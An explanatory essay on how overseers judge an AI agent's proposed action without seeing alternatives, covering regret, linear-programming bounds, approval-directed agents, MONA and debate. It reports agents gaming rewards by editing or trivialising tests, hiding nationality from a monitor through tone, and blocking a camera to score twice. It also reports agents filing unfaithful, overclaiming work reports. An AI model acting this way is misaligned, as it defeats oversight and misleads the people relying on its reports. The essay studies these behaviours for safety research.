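# Judging an AI agent's action without seeing the alternatives

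## Why approving an action differs from checking an answer

An AI agent is a program, today usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as editing files, running commands, placing orders and sending messages. Some of these actions can do damage or are hard to undo, so the people who deploy agents often have an overseer, either a person or a second AI system, who approves, rejects or rates what the agent proposes to do. The overseer usually looks at one proposed action at a time and decides whether to allow it.

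The overseer usually does not see what else the agent could have done. The agent's option set is all the actions or plans open to it, including those no one has thought of. An overseer can know a lot about the proposal and almost nothing about the rest of the option set. In that case, the overseer can establish that the proposed action is good enough, but can rarely establish that the agent had nothing better available.

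### Correct, acceptable, best

An overseer might ask whether an answer is correct, whether an action is acceptable, or whether an action is the best available. These questions are easy to confuse, but they need different evidence.

If someone asks an agent for the product of 17 and 23 and it answers 391, a checker only needs to redo the multiplication. The checker doesn't have to compare 391 with other answers, because none could be more correct.

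An action is acceptable when its value to the overseer reaches a stated minimum. Suppose an office manager asks an agent to book a room for forty people, near the station, for under 2,000 dollars. The manager can check the proposed booking against each condition without knowing about any other room. There may be a nicer room for half the price, but that doesn't affect whether this one is acceptable.

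An action is best, by the overseer's standard, when no other action in the option set is better. Calling the booked room the best is therefore a claim about every room in town, and a single better room would make it false. The manager can visit the booked room and find it excellent without knowing whether it is the best. In symbols, let $v(a)$ be the value of action $a$ and $m$ the minimum acceptable value. Then $a$ is acceptable if $v(a) \ge m$, which takes one evaluation to check, and best if $v(a) \ge v(b)$ for every $b$ in the option set.

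Complexity theory, which sorts problems by how much computation they need, makes a similar distinction. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) compares a human who judges an AI system's output to a fast checking procedure. Problems of the form "there is an $x$ that passes the check" belong to the class NP, whose solutions are easy to verify once found. Problems of the form "there is an $x$ that passes against every $y$" belong to a higher class, which most theorists believe is strictly harder. Finding a plan that meets a minimum standard is a problem of the first form, and finding a plan that no other plan beats is one of the second. The paper offers the classes only as an analogy, since human judgment is not an algorithm, but the claim that a plan is the best covers every alternative, whoever judges it.

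Judging without seeing the alternatives is difficult whenever the overseer's standard refers to them, which can happen with answers as well as actions. Irving and colleagues give the example of a traveller who asks where to go on vacation and is told "Alaska". Nothing in that answer shows whether a better destination exists. Similarly, an answer to "What is the best move?" in the board game Go is a claim about every legal move. Some actions, however, can be judged almost entirely on correctness, such as when an agent is told to restore a file from last night's backup.

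### Why the alternatives stay hidden

The plainest reason is the number of alternatives. An agent that picks among ten tool calls at each of twenty steps has $10^{20}$ possible sequences, even without counting the different text it could put into each call. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that nobody can list all the possible action sequences in advance, because developers build agents to work across many settings without step-by-step instructions. Even a single assignment can produce this problem. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that carries out a quantitative social science project involving many decisions, each with several plausible choices, so the finished paper reflects only one of many possible combinations.

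The agent may also generate several plans and submit only one, and the overseer doesn't see the rest. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), a study of live oversight in a simulated back office, an AI supervisor receives a prompt before every irreversible action. The prompt contains the task, the agent's instructions, the available tools, the steps so far and the pending action. It has no field for actions the agent considered and rejected.

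The candidates an agent discards can be better than the one it keeps. In *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), groups of language-model agents answered 2,450 medical reasoning questions and reported the right answer about 41 to 42 percent of the time. They would have scored 13 to 14 percentage points higher if they had reported the right answer whenever at least one member started with it. When the most common first answer was wrong and a minority had the right one, an open committee of agents chose the popular wrong answer 73 percent of the time. The researchers could count these losses because the questions came with an answer key, but a user who saw only the reported answer could not have counted them. Business plans and code redesigns have no answer key.

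Waiting for results does not show whether another action would have been better either, because only the action taken produces an outcome. If the meeting goes well, the office manager learns something about the room the agent booked but nothing about the others. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems by reward, study this as the bandit problem, in which a gambler faces a row of slot machines and each pull reveals only that machine's payout. An overseer who must approve one contract sees only one outcome and cannot explore the alternatives as a gambler with a thousand pulls can.

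Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, examine the same limit in deployed assistants. The assistant makes one live attempt at each task as it arrives, and the user gives one piece of feedback and moves on. Whether that attempt was good or poor, better ways of doing the task may remain untried. The researchers therefore save the starting state of each task and let the agent make seven more attempts in isolated copies. With a simulated user and a small open model, training that included these extra attempts raised the average score on a stream of AI-research tasks by 10.66 points over an untrained copy of the model, compared with 5.63 points for training on the live attempts alone.

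So unexplored alternatives were useful, but the user never evaluated the extra attempts. A frozen copy of the model scored them using a rubric built from the feedback on the live attempt, and its scores tended to be higher than the true ones. The method uses alternatives in training without showing them to the overseer. It also requires copying the situation, which is easy for a folder of spreadsheets but impossible for an email that a customer has already read.

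Another obstacle is that the agent often writes the description the overseer relies on. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) notes that when developers do little code review, the agent's own report may be their main basis for accepting the work. It found unfaithful claims in 37.24 percent of the reports sampled. In tests reported in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9 percent of runs. Depending on the model, 59 to 96 percent of the incomplete runs ended in a misleading report that either claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap.

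Those figures concern things the agents did, which investigators could check against a record. A statement about what an agent might have done is harder to check. If an agent reports that it compared six suppliers and chose the cheapest, a reviewer can confirm from the log that it compared six, but not that no other supplier was cheaper.

An overseer who was good at inventing plans could get around much of this by thinking of an alternative and comparing the two. But people often give a task to an agent because they lack the skill or time to do it well themselves. Irving and colleagues use the example of AlphaZero, a program that plays Go far better than any human. A person shown one of its moves cannot judge the move's quality without being roughly as strong a player. The supervisor in *ReplayRCA* has the same handicap. It may step in only once per run, it must write the replacement action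 itself, and interrupting an agent that would have succeeded counts against it. In debate, an oversight method in which two AI systems argue against each other before a judge, a rival system searches for the better alternative instead.

Some of these obstacles are easier to remove than others. A developer could already log an agent's discarded plans, and an independent system could write the description. But logs can't include the outcome of an action nobody took, or plans that neither the agent nor the overseer has thought of.

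### Regret, and an example with four plans

Regret, the standard measure of the loss from a hidden alternative, is the value of the best available action minus the value of the action taken. A made-up example shows how regret arises.

An agent looks for ways to do a task and finds four plans. Each plan has a value to the overseer, $v$, and an appeal, $u$, which stands for whatever the agent actually selects for.

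| Plan | Value to the overseer ($v$) | Appeal in the agent's selection ($u$) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 9 |
| B | 7 | 5 |
| C | 9 | 2 |
| D | −3 | 10 |

The overseer approves any plan with a positive $v$ and, for simplicity, judges the $v$ of a submitted plan without error. Plan D has the highest $u$, but the overseer would reject it. The agent therefore submits A, which has the highest $u$ among the plans that would pass. The overseer correctly applies its rule and approves A. Plan C was worth 9 and A is worth 4, so regret is 5.

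The overseer cannot detect this by studying plan A more closely, because it would have the same evidence if the agent's only options had been A and D. The agent would still have submitted A, and the overseer would still have found a value of 4 and approved the plan, but regret would have been zero.

Now suppose the overseer sees both A and B and picks A, perhaps because the agent described A more attractively. Regret is still 5, but it has two sources. The best plan on the table was B, worth 7, while the best plan in existence was C, worth 9. That difference of 2 is the loss from missing candidates: nobody put C before the overseer. The remaining 3, the difference between B and A, is the loss from wrong selection, since the overseer had B in hand and passed it over. If $X$ is the option set, $S$ is the set of candidates shown and $a$ is the one chosen, then

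$$\max_{x \in X} v(x) - v(a) = \Big[\max_{x \in X} v(x) - \max_{x \in S} v(x)\Big] + \Big[\max_{x \in S} v(x) - v(a)\Big].$$

The first bracket is the loss from missing candidates and the second is the loss from wrong selection, and they need different fixes. An overseer who sees A and B and correctly picks B still has a regret of 2, which better judgment can't reduce. If the overseer sees all four plans and picks A, its regret is 5, and showing it more candidates won't help. In the original case, the overseer sees only A, so the whole regret of 5 comes from missing candidates.

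Tan and colleagues use the same split, under the names "coverage gap" and "selection error", for an agent that samples several attempts and keeps the one with the highest estimated score. They also prove that if each estimate is off by at most $\epsilon$, apart from any error that all the candidates share, the loss from wrong selection is at most $2\epsilon$. In the worst case, the estimates underrate the best candidate by $\epsilon$ and overrate a poorer one by $\epsilon$. Extra candidates are therefore worth having, on average, whenever they reduce the loss from missing candidates by more than $2\epsilon$. In the four-plan example, adding B to A reduces that loss by 3, so an overseer is certain to gain from seeing B if their ratings err by less than 1.5, but may gain nothing if their errors are larger.

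Ji and colleagues observe that no selection rule, however good, can recover a correct answer if none of the candidates contains it.

The $u$ column ranks the plans D, A, B, C, exactly the reverse of the overseer's order, so the agent may seem to be working against the overseer. The example uses total conflict to make the mismatch easy to see, but a much milder one would still produce some regret. If the two rankings agreed, the agent would submit C, and the overseer's ignorance of the other plans would cause no regret.

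A mismatch can also arise without malice or any other intention. Training rewards what the trainers can measure, and $u$ is whatever tendency results. A plan might score high on $u$ because it is short, or because it resembles plans that earned good ratings before. Li and colleagues note that even slightly misconfigured training environments for software engineering often lead AI systems to cheat, for example by editing the test cases so that they always pass. That would be a plan D, and an attentive overseer may well catch it. A plan A is harder to object to because the repair is real and the tests pass without being altered, even though the code is now harder to maintain than it needed to be.

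### When an upper bound does the work

An overseer can sometimes tell that no alternative would have been much better than the agent's plan without seeing any of them, if it knows an upper limit on what any plan could achieve. Suppose a company wants to cut a bill of 100, and the agent's plan saves 95. No plan can save more than the whole bill, so the best alternative would save at most 5 more. In general, if no plan can be worth more than $U$ and action $a$ is worth $v(a)$, the regret of taking $a$ is at most $U - v(a)$.

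The same ceiling is nearly useless for judging a plan that saves 40, which might be the best possible plan or might save 60 less than the best one. The ceiling also limits only the amount saved. If the bill is for heating, switching the heating off would save nearly all of it, but an overseer who also cares about keeping staff warm should not treat the saving as the plan's overall value.

Linear programming gives the cleanest ceilings. A linear program asks for the quantities that maximise a weighted sum, such as profit, subject to limits that are also weighted sums. In *COS 330*, a set of Princeton lecture notes, Weinberg (2025) describes a seller with 3 oranges, 10 bananas and 6 strawberries. A litre of orange-banana smoothie uses 1 orange and 2 bananas and earns 5 dollars; a litre of strawberry-banana uses 2 strawberries and 1 banana and earns 4; a litre of the mixed kind uses one of each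 fruit and earns 6. The litres made of each are $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$. Somebody proposes making 3 litres each of the first two, for a profit of 27 dollars. Adding five times the orange limit, $x_1 + x_3 \le 3$, to twice the strawberry limit, $2x_2 + x_3 \le 6$, gives $5x_1 + 4x_2 + 7x_3 \le 27$. Profit is $5x_1 + 4x_2 + 6x_3$, which can't be larger than the left-hand side, so no plan earns more than 27. The multipliers (5 for oranges, 2 for strawberries, 0 for bananas) solve a companion problem called the dual, which looks for the non-negative multipliers that give the lowest valid ceiling. Any such multipliers that cover the profit on every product give a true ceiling, which is called weak duality. Strong duality adds that whenever the best value is finite, some set of multipliers gives a ceiling equal to it.

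This arithmetic check appeals to an overseer because it is short and doesn't require trusting the agent. The agent can supply the multipliers along with the plan, and if they are wrong, the check fails. But the overseer must be sure that the program uses the real limits and profits.

A looser ceiling is still useful because it limits how far the plan can fall short of the best alternative. Conitzer, in *Lecture notes 4*, works through a plan worth 13 and derives ceilings of 16, then 15, then 13 by trying different multipliers. An overseer who had only reached 15 would know that the plan is at most 2 below the best possible. The main caveat, which Conitzer also gives, is that when the quantities must be whole numbers, the ceiling from the linear program remains valid but is in general higher than any achievable value, so it may fail to certify the best plan.

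More work can close that gap, even when there are far too many options to list. In the University of Waterloo's *korea81998* project, William Cook and three colleagues found a walking tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea and proved that, on their table of walking times, no other order of visits is even one second shorter. The number of possible tours is roughly 2 followed by 367,308 zeroes. Since the aim was to minimise time, they needed a lower bound instead of an upper one, and they raised it by adding constraints and splitting the problem into cases. According to the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*, Keld Helsgaun, one of the four, had the tour about a day after he received the data. Proving it optimal took about two more months, and the whole computation used roughly 44 years of processor time.

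An overseer will seldom want to spend that much effort to rule out every better alternative, and may not need to. The University of Waterloo page gives no proof that its tour of 1.33 billion stars is the shortest, but a linear-programming bound guarantees that the tour is at most 1.0038 times the shortest possible length.

All of this requires a written objective and written constraints. For a tour, the objective gives each route a single number. An agent that reorganises a codebase or plans a hiring round has no objective that precise, and a guessed limit on how good an action could be may be wrong. In such tasks the overseer must either see more of the alternatives or accept an action that meets a set standard, which economists call satisficing.

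## Approval-directed agents: an overseer who rates each action

An agent could rank the alternatives itself by its overseer's standard, so that the overseer doesn't have to compare them. Paul Christiano, who later wrote the debate proposal with Irving and Amodei, suggested this in 2014 in *Approval directed agents*. In his example, an AI agent named Arthur estimates how highly its human overseer, Hugh, would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano calls such an agent approval-directed, in contrast to a goal-directed agent, which takes whatever action it expects to best promote some outcome.

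Hugh doesn't have to rate or even see every action, because Arthur predicts the rating Hugh would give. If $R(a)$ is the rating Hugh would give action $a$ after long thought, Arthur takes the action that maximises $E[R(a)]$, where the expectation is over Arthur's uncertainty about Hugh's rating.

In the earlier example with four plans, the agent submitted the most appealing plan, A, which was worth 4 to the overseer, even though plan C was worth 9. Arthur would instead choose the plan with the highest predicted rating from Hugh. If the predicted ratings match the plans' true values, Arthur chooses C, and Hugh loses nothing by not seeing the full list.

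### The weaker of the two sets the limit

Arthur can fail to choose plan C in two ways. It may never think of C, or it may think of C but correctly predict that Hugh would give it only a 3 because the plan depends on a technique he doesn't understand. In both cases Arthur takes B, worth 7, and the regret is 2. The loss comes from missing candidates in the first case and from wrong selection in the second.

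Arthur, the agent, takes an action only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, the overseer. Christiano concludes that the weaker of the two limits the quality of the decisions. If Arthur played chess, it would make the moves Hugh thinks are good, even when it could find better ones. This raises the question of why Hugh would want Arthur.

Arthur saves Hugh time, and Hugh can oversee many such agents at once. Arthur can predict how Hugh would rate a decision if he could spend far longer on it than is practical, with powerful computers, assistants and hindsight to help him. This hypothetical Hugh can be a much better judge than the one who would otherwise do the work. Hugh can also rate smaller decisions. Instead of rating a chess program's final move, he might rate its choices about which lines of play to explore, and a system built from billions of such choices could play far better than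 he does. Arthur can help Hugh become a better overseer, or oversee a more capable successor.

Christiano also expects approval-directed agents to fail gracefully. If Hugh is apathetic and would rate actions only superficially, Arthur does careless work, which Hugh will probably notice. An agent with a slightly wrong goal might instead work against its user and hide it. If Arthur is smarter than Hugh expects, the drawback is that Arthur can't use all its intelligence to devise excellent plans. Christiano calls this a serious problem but thinks trial and error can fix it.

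Trial and error works better for some of these faults than for others. Hugh can see when work is careless. But if Arthur rejects an excellent plan because Hugh would not have appreciated it, Hugh still receives decent work and has no particular reason to change anything.

### The bridge

The obvious way for Hugh to rate actions is to give the best one a 1 and all others a 0, but this can go wrong. Christiano gives an example in which Arthur must decide whether to drive across a bridge. Arthur thinks the bridge has a 1 percent chance of collapsing, and that Hugh knows for certain whether it will.

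Under the obvious rule, crossing gets a 1 if the bridge would hold and a 0 if it would collapse, so its expected rating is 0.99. Taking a detour is the best action only if the bridge would collapse, so its expected rating is 0.01, and Arthur drives across.

Suppose instead that Hugh's ratings reflect how good or bad each result is. With made-up numbers, a safe crossing gets 1, the detour gets 0.995 because it wastes a little time, and a collapse gets 0.

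| Rating rule | Action | If the bridge holds (99%) | If it collapses (1%) | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the best action scores | Cross | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Only the best action scores | Detour | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Graded | Cross | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Graded | Detour | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.995 |

Now Arthur takes the detour. Crossing has the same ratings under both rules, but only the first rule treats an unnecessary detour as just as bad as a collapsed bridge.

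The first rule rewards Arthur only when its regret is zero and ignores how large the regret is otherwise. Crossing has zero regret 99 percent of the time. But on the graded scale, its expected regret is 1 percent of 0.995, or about 0.01, while the detour's is 99 percent of 0.005, or about half as much. An overseer who rewards only "the best" therefore doesn't tell the agent how bad its mistakes would be.

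Christiano gives two remedies and thinks Hugh should probably use both. One is to judge the decision by what Arthur knew at the time. Hugh would rate crossing the bridge highly only if Arthur knew it was safe, and would otherwise mark the crossing down as reckless, even if the bridge held. To do this, Hugh needs to know what Arthur was thinking and which possibilities it considered. The other is to use the graded scale, with a very bad rating for a collapse and a small penalty for too much caution.

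Grading is hard when one of the possible outcomes is a disaster. If a safe crossing scores 1 and a collapse 0, Arthur takes the detour only when its rating is higher than the probability that the bridge holds. A detour rating of 0.9, a seemingly mild penalty for being late, would send Arthur across any bridge with less than a 10 percent chance of collapsing. Hugh therefore has to fit all the ordinary differences between actions into a narrow range at the top of the scale, where small errors can change what Arthur does.

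### A second learner that can object

*Concrete approval-directed agents*, a more detailed version of the proposal, describes a procedure that Christiano thought programmers could already code, although he expected it to perform poorly at first. The procedure uses two learning algorithms, A, which proposes actions, and B, which can challenge them.

1. The system asks A for an action. With 99 percent probability, it takes that action and moves on to the next decision.
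2. In the remaining 1 percent of cases, the system asks B whether to challenge the action. If B doesn't, the system takes the action and B gets a payoff of 0.
3. If B does challenge it, the system asks a human operator to score both the proposal and the challenge.
4. The operator can start more approval-directed agents to help find and weigh faults in the proposal. These agents skip the 99 percent shortcut, so every action they propose is open to challenge.
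5. The operator gives A a payoff of plus or minus 1, depending on whether the proposal seems good, and gives B plus or minus 1, depending on whether the challenge was appropriate.
6. The system discards the proposal without acting on it and asks A for another.

Both algorithms learn only from the rounds that are scored, so they learn to act as if every round will be scored. This lets a small amount of human attention shape many actions. If B thinks the operator will agree with a challenge with probability $q$, its expected payoff from challenging is $q - (1 - q) = 2q - 1$. Staying silent gives it 0, so B does better by challenging only when $q$ is above one half.

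The bridge example applies here too. A payoff of plus or minus 1 can't show whether a proposal was slightly wasteful or disastrous, so the operator would have to rely on judging what A knew at the time. Christiano's summary of the scheme allows any score within a range, which would let the operator grade how good or bad a proposal is.

The procedure does little to reveal better alternatives, because B's whole output is a single bit: challenge or don't. If A proposes the plan worth 4, B can signal that something is wrong but can't put forward the plan worth 9. The operator could ask the extra agents to look for other plans, but Christiano gives them the job of finding faults in the one proposed. A plan can have no fault except that a better one exists. (In debate, the opposing system can put forward a rival plan of its own.)

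Christiano says the scheme depends on a few hopes. AI systems must be nearly as good at explaining their choices as they are at making them. An operator with AI assistants must be able to judge a proposal as if she were as smart as those assistants. A must also not find ineffective actions that are immune to criticism, such as one that compromises the operator's software when she looks at it.

Explaining an action to a person is a lot to ask even of simple machines. Christiano points out that training a drone on how well it flies seems much easier than building one that can explain why a particular motor adjustment was right. He once recommended passing the output of A and B through a slightly less intelligent filter before the operator saw it. He dropped the idea after realising that A and B might communicate with the filter, and remarked that this might be a bad omen.

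### Approving only what the overseer understands

Hugh's limits matter most when an agent proposes something that works for reasons he can't follow. In 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, a podcast interview, Christiano imagines an AI that wants to design a particle accelerator a certain way and justifies it with a physics argument the overseer can't understand. The overseer can approve the design and see whether it turns out well, or refuse because he doesn't understand it. If he always refuses, he permanently gives up a large range of things the AI could do.

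Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written a good deal about AI safety, asked Christiano in an online discussion why it wasn't enough for the overseer to give a low rating to any action whose rationale he can't see. This would limit the agent to the overseer's level for now, but the overseer could improve later through amplification, in which a person works with copies of the current AI system to judge the next one. Dai also suggested having the agent explain its reasons along with the action.

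Christiano replied that some actions work in practice for reasons that are very hard to discover, and that intelligent behaviour may depend heavily on regularities that are this hard to explain. An overseer who insists on understanding can never approve such an action. Amplification may not solve this, because by the time the overseer understands the action, a more capable agent will have found others that he doesn't. Explanations are of limited help, because an overseer sometimes needs to hear why an action is bad, and the agent proposing it has little reason to tell him.

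Dai then asked why the overseer couldn't just approve an action that has led to good results in the past, without knowing why it works. Christiano answered that the agent might know something about those results that the overseer doesn't. For example, if someone rewards an AI system whenever their computers appear not to have been attacked, the system might learn to disable whatever would reveal an attack, so the record would look excellent even after an attack.

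Dai next suggested that the overseer ask how much he would approve of the action if he had thought of it himself. The overseer would sometimes be wrong, but people who make their own decisions are sometimes wrong too. Christiano thought the two cases differed, because someone who works out a sophisticated plan usually knows why it should work. The exceptions are plans found by luck or through a very powerful search, and training an agent to win approval is such a search.

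Suppose that one bad plan in a thousand comes with a case persuasive enough to fool the overseer. He will almost certainly reject a bad plan picked at random. But an agent that can search through 10,000 bad plans will find about ten that would fool him, and it can submit the one with the most persuasive case. The overseer judges equally well in both situations, but his rare mistakes become common when the agent can choose which plan he sees. In *Concrete approval-directed agents*, Christiano raises the related worry that more sophisticated systems may find unintended ways to make a user express approval.

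Christiano and Dai did not fully settle the matter. Christiano conceded that overseers also need to reason that an action will probably work because similar ones have worked before. Otherwise, their agents would fall behind those trained on results. But this reasoning brings back the same risk, even if the overseer never waits to see how a particular action turns out. Dai pointed out that people making their own decisions can make the same mistake, for example by repeating a security measure that only appeared to work because it had confused the attack detector.

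### Training an agent on the overseer's foresight

About ten years after Christiano's proposal, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested a training method based on a similar idea in *MONA*. The method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, rewards an agent for how useful each action looks to the overseer in advance and ignores what happens afterward. They designed it to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps working together.

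In ordinary reinforcement learning, training adjusts the action at step $i$ to maximise the reward for that step plus the expected rewards for all later steps:

$$r(s_i, a_i) + E\Big[\sum_{j>i} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\Big],$$

where $s$ is the situation, $a$ the action and $\gamma$ a discount on later rewards. MONA replaces the sum with the overseer's approval, $r^A$, which is an estimate of how much the action improves future prospects:

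$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer already expects to be useful. It gains nothing from an early step that sets up a later trick, unless the overseer approves of the early step for its own reasons.

Over a whole training run, the overseer sees alternatives one at a time. The agent tries many actions, the overseer scores each one separately, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. But training can reinforce only what the agent happens to try. *MONA three month later*, a follow-up post, reports that the model in an early version of one experiment rarely tried to cheat, so ordinary training and MONA both produced safe behaviour.

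In the first of the three main experiments, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a small programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how well they covered the problem. The code's score depended on how many of the agent's own tests it passed. Under ordinary training, a high score for the code also rewarded the earlier step of writing the tests, so the agent learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA agent, trained with the same scores, had a lower measured reward but wrote better code. The pattern held across ten training runs of each kind.

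In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant based on the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the made-up data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. The agent with ordinary training scored higher than was possible without using nationality, yet almost never set off the monitor, because it had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the rewritten text. The tone was favourable for a Welsh teacher whose income barely exceeded her expenses, but doubtful for an English teacher with identical finances. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, but the MONA agent's did not.

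In the third experiment, an agent pushes boxes into a hole on a small grid monitored by a camera. The episode ends once the camera detects a box going in, but an agent that first blocks the camera with one box can push both in and collect the reward twice. Farquhar and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the agents were trained to optimize. Agents trained on only the next step behaved as intended, and those trained over longer horizons learned to block the camera. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the final figures from the team's released data for a version that trained a neural network. With ordinary training, the agent cheated in 91.5 percent of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7 percent. With MONA, it never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9 percent. According to *MONA three month later*, MONA could also remove the cheating from an agent that started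 out doing it.

These results are good evidence that cutting off feedback from later steps removes the reward for this kind of trick, but weaker evidence about whether human foresight is good enough to replace that feedback. In the coding and loan experiments, the approval was a narrow automated score, and in the grid world the researchers calculated it from a policy they already knew behaved well. When they added random errors to the grid-world approval, the agent needed a longer training horizon to do the task well. Even with large errors, though, the agent performed well without cheating for at least one horizon length.

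A further result from Farquhar and colleagues bears on Dai's suggestion that the overseer look at the record. In the loan task, they tried basing approval on results. They had a frozen model finish each application from the agent's summary, and used the quality of its decision as the approval for that summary. The agent soon learned to hint at nationality through its tone, the frozen model responded to the hints, and the cheating returned. An overseer who approves whatever turns out well also rewards tricks he hasn't noticed. They therefore want approval to depend on whether the overseer thinks a plan is good before it is carried out. They warn that even using a prediction market to judge plans could cause trouble, because traders might predict a high score without mentioning the trick behind it.

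### What the agent gives up

This rule has the drawback Christiano described. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate it with Move 37 from the second game of the 2016 match in which the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought the move was a blunder and only later recognised it as brilliant, so an agent trained on their approval would have had great difficulty learning it. In Go, the rules define winning exactly, so a baffling move that wins is a good move. With a less reliable measure of success, a baffling plan that scores well might be brilliant or might exploit a flaw in the measure, and the overseer may be unable to tell which.

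Despite this loss, an overseer who judges positions accurately can train an agent that plays better than he does. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the reward an expert would go on to collect after each action, the MONA agent earns at least as much as the expert. At every step the agent takes the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards, and since the expert's own choice is always among the options, the agent can't do worse. But the proof assumes that the overseer's judgments are accurate, which is hardest to ensure for the unfamiliar actions where an agent might add the most.

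MONA also does not help when a single action is enough to cheat. In the coding task, the agent could write a program that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval itself, for example by making a plan sound better than it is. The team advised developers to keep each step small enough to evaluate accurately. It did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, where it thought better monitoring would probably be enough.

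A practical system would also need a way to predict the overseer's approval, since no person could rate every action. Heath tried this in the camera world by training simple classifiers to estimate how likely each action was to belong to intended behaviour and how likely it was to belong to cheating, then using the difference between the two estimates as the approval. The best of the resulting agents never cheated but behaved as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most of the results come from single runs. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that has barely learned to do anything has little opportunity to cheat, so the absence of cheating is only weak evidence that predicted approval is safe.

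### A defence for sceptics of amplification

Christiano's answer to Hugh's limits relied on amplification to make Hugh a better judge. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who doubts that this would ever produce very powerful AI, argues in *Act based approval directed agents for IDA skeptics* (2026) that the idea of approval-directed agents is worth keeping anyway. (IDA stands for iterated distillation and amplification, the full name of Christiano's programme.)

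Byrnes builds on an argument by the researcher Abram Demski. An agent that tries to maximise the approval it will receive has a reason to deceive or brainwash its overseer. One that asks what the overseer would think of the plan now doesn't, because an overseer who hasn't been brainwashed will object to a plan to brainwash them.

Byrnes sees two unsolved problems with this. First, the work would probably take billions or trillions of plan evaluations, far more than people could do, so the system would need a learned model of the human overseer, and that model might be wrong. Second, even an accurate model would be limited by what the overseer knows. If the AI is inventing new nanotechnology and considers a plan full of concepts that no person has heard of, a model of a present-day human couldn't evaluate it.

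Byrnes draws his evidence that the idea can work from human pride. Suppose Alex greatly admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex would love to have Hugh's approval, but he won't trick Hugh into thinking he is honest, even if he is sure the trick would succeed, because the Hugh he imagines disapproves as soon as he thinks of it. Byrnes takes this as a sign that a general intelligence can work by something like approval-direction. He doesn't claim to know how to build it into an AI system or whether it would solve either problem.

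A commenter objected that nothing corrects an imagined overseer whose approval drifts away from what is actually good. The commenter also wondered whether Hugh's limits affect people too, and whether the most gifted people tend to choose mathematics over philosophy or long-term strategy because others can check their work in mathematics. Byrnes replied that he meant something narrower. A string theorist might take pride in living up to the standards of Jesus or a cartoon character, neither of whom could assess a paper on string theory. Such approval could keep an agent honest even if its overseer did not understand the physics, but it would not help the agent choose between two honest plans.

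## Debate between rival proposals

In Christiano's procedure with two learning algorithms, the second can only challenge a proposal or stay silent. In *Optimizing with comparisons*, a post on the reference website Arbital, he notes that he has also described approval-directed schemes in which a critic can make a counterproposal. Debate is built around such rival proposals. In the 2018 version by Irving and colleagues, two AI systems, Alice and Bob, receive the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge decides which said the most useful true thing. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

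"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a traveller who asks where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the judge leans back towards Alaska. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one debater resigns because they no longer expect another statement to change the judge's mind. The judge's feeling of certainty is a poor signal to stop, because the judge might have felt sure of Bali after two statements and of Alaska after three, each time without knowing the next fact.

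### Why two statements could be enough

The passport exchange corrects the judge's view of two destinations. Alice and Bob search for other destinations earlier, when they choose their answers. Irving and colleagues argue that, under ideal conditions, those two answers are enough to find the best destination. If the judge can rank any pair of destinations correctly, and Bob can find a better destination than Alice's whenever one exists, then Bob can beat any opening answer except the best. Alice wants to win, so she opens with the best destination.

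In symbols, Alice's answer $x$ is safe if the option set $X$ contains no $y$ that the judge prefers to $x$. When the judge's preferences follow the true values $v$, the safe answers are exactly those with the highest $v$. (If two answers tie for best, the argument also needs a rule that Bob must do strictly better to win.)

The judge compares two destinations and never sees a list of the others. If Bob is good at finding better places and wants to win, his failure to beat Alice's answer is reasonable evidence that nowhere else in the world is better.

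In the earlier four-plan example, a single agent submitted plan A, worth 4, although B was worth 7 and C was worth 9. Now suppose Alice and Bob both know all four plans. If Alice proposes A, Bob wins with B or C. If she proposes B, he wins with C. Only C is safe, so she proposes it, and regret falls from 5 to 0 even though the judge sees at most two of the plans. Both agents now choose plans by their chance of winning, which depends on how the judge ranks them.

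Comparing two plans may also be easier than rating one. In the Arbital post, Christiano says he finds it hard to rate an action in isolation, because the rating depends on what the system is capable of and what else it could have done. It is difficult to make ratings on a fixed scale both sensitive enough to reward small improvements and consistent from one action to the next. A judge who only has to say which of two plans is better avoids this problem.

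Irving and colleagues intend debate mainly as a way to train AI systems. After training, an agent can give its opening answer without a debate. The user then sees only one proposal, and has to trust that rivals in training were good enough to beat weak opening answers.

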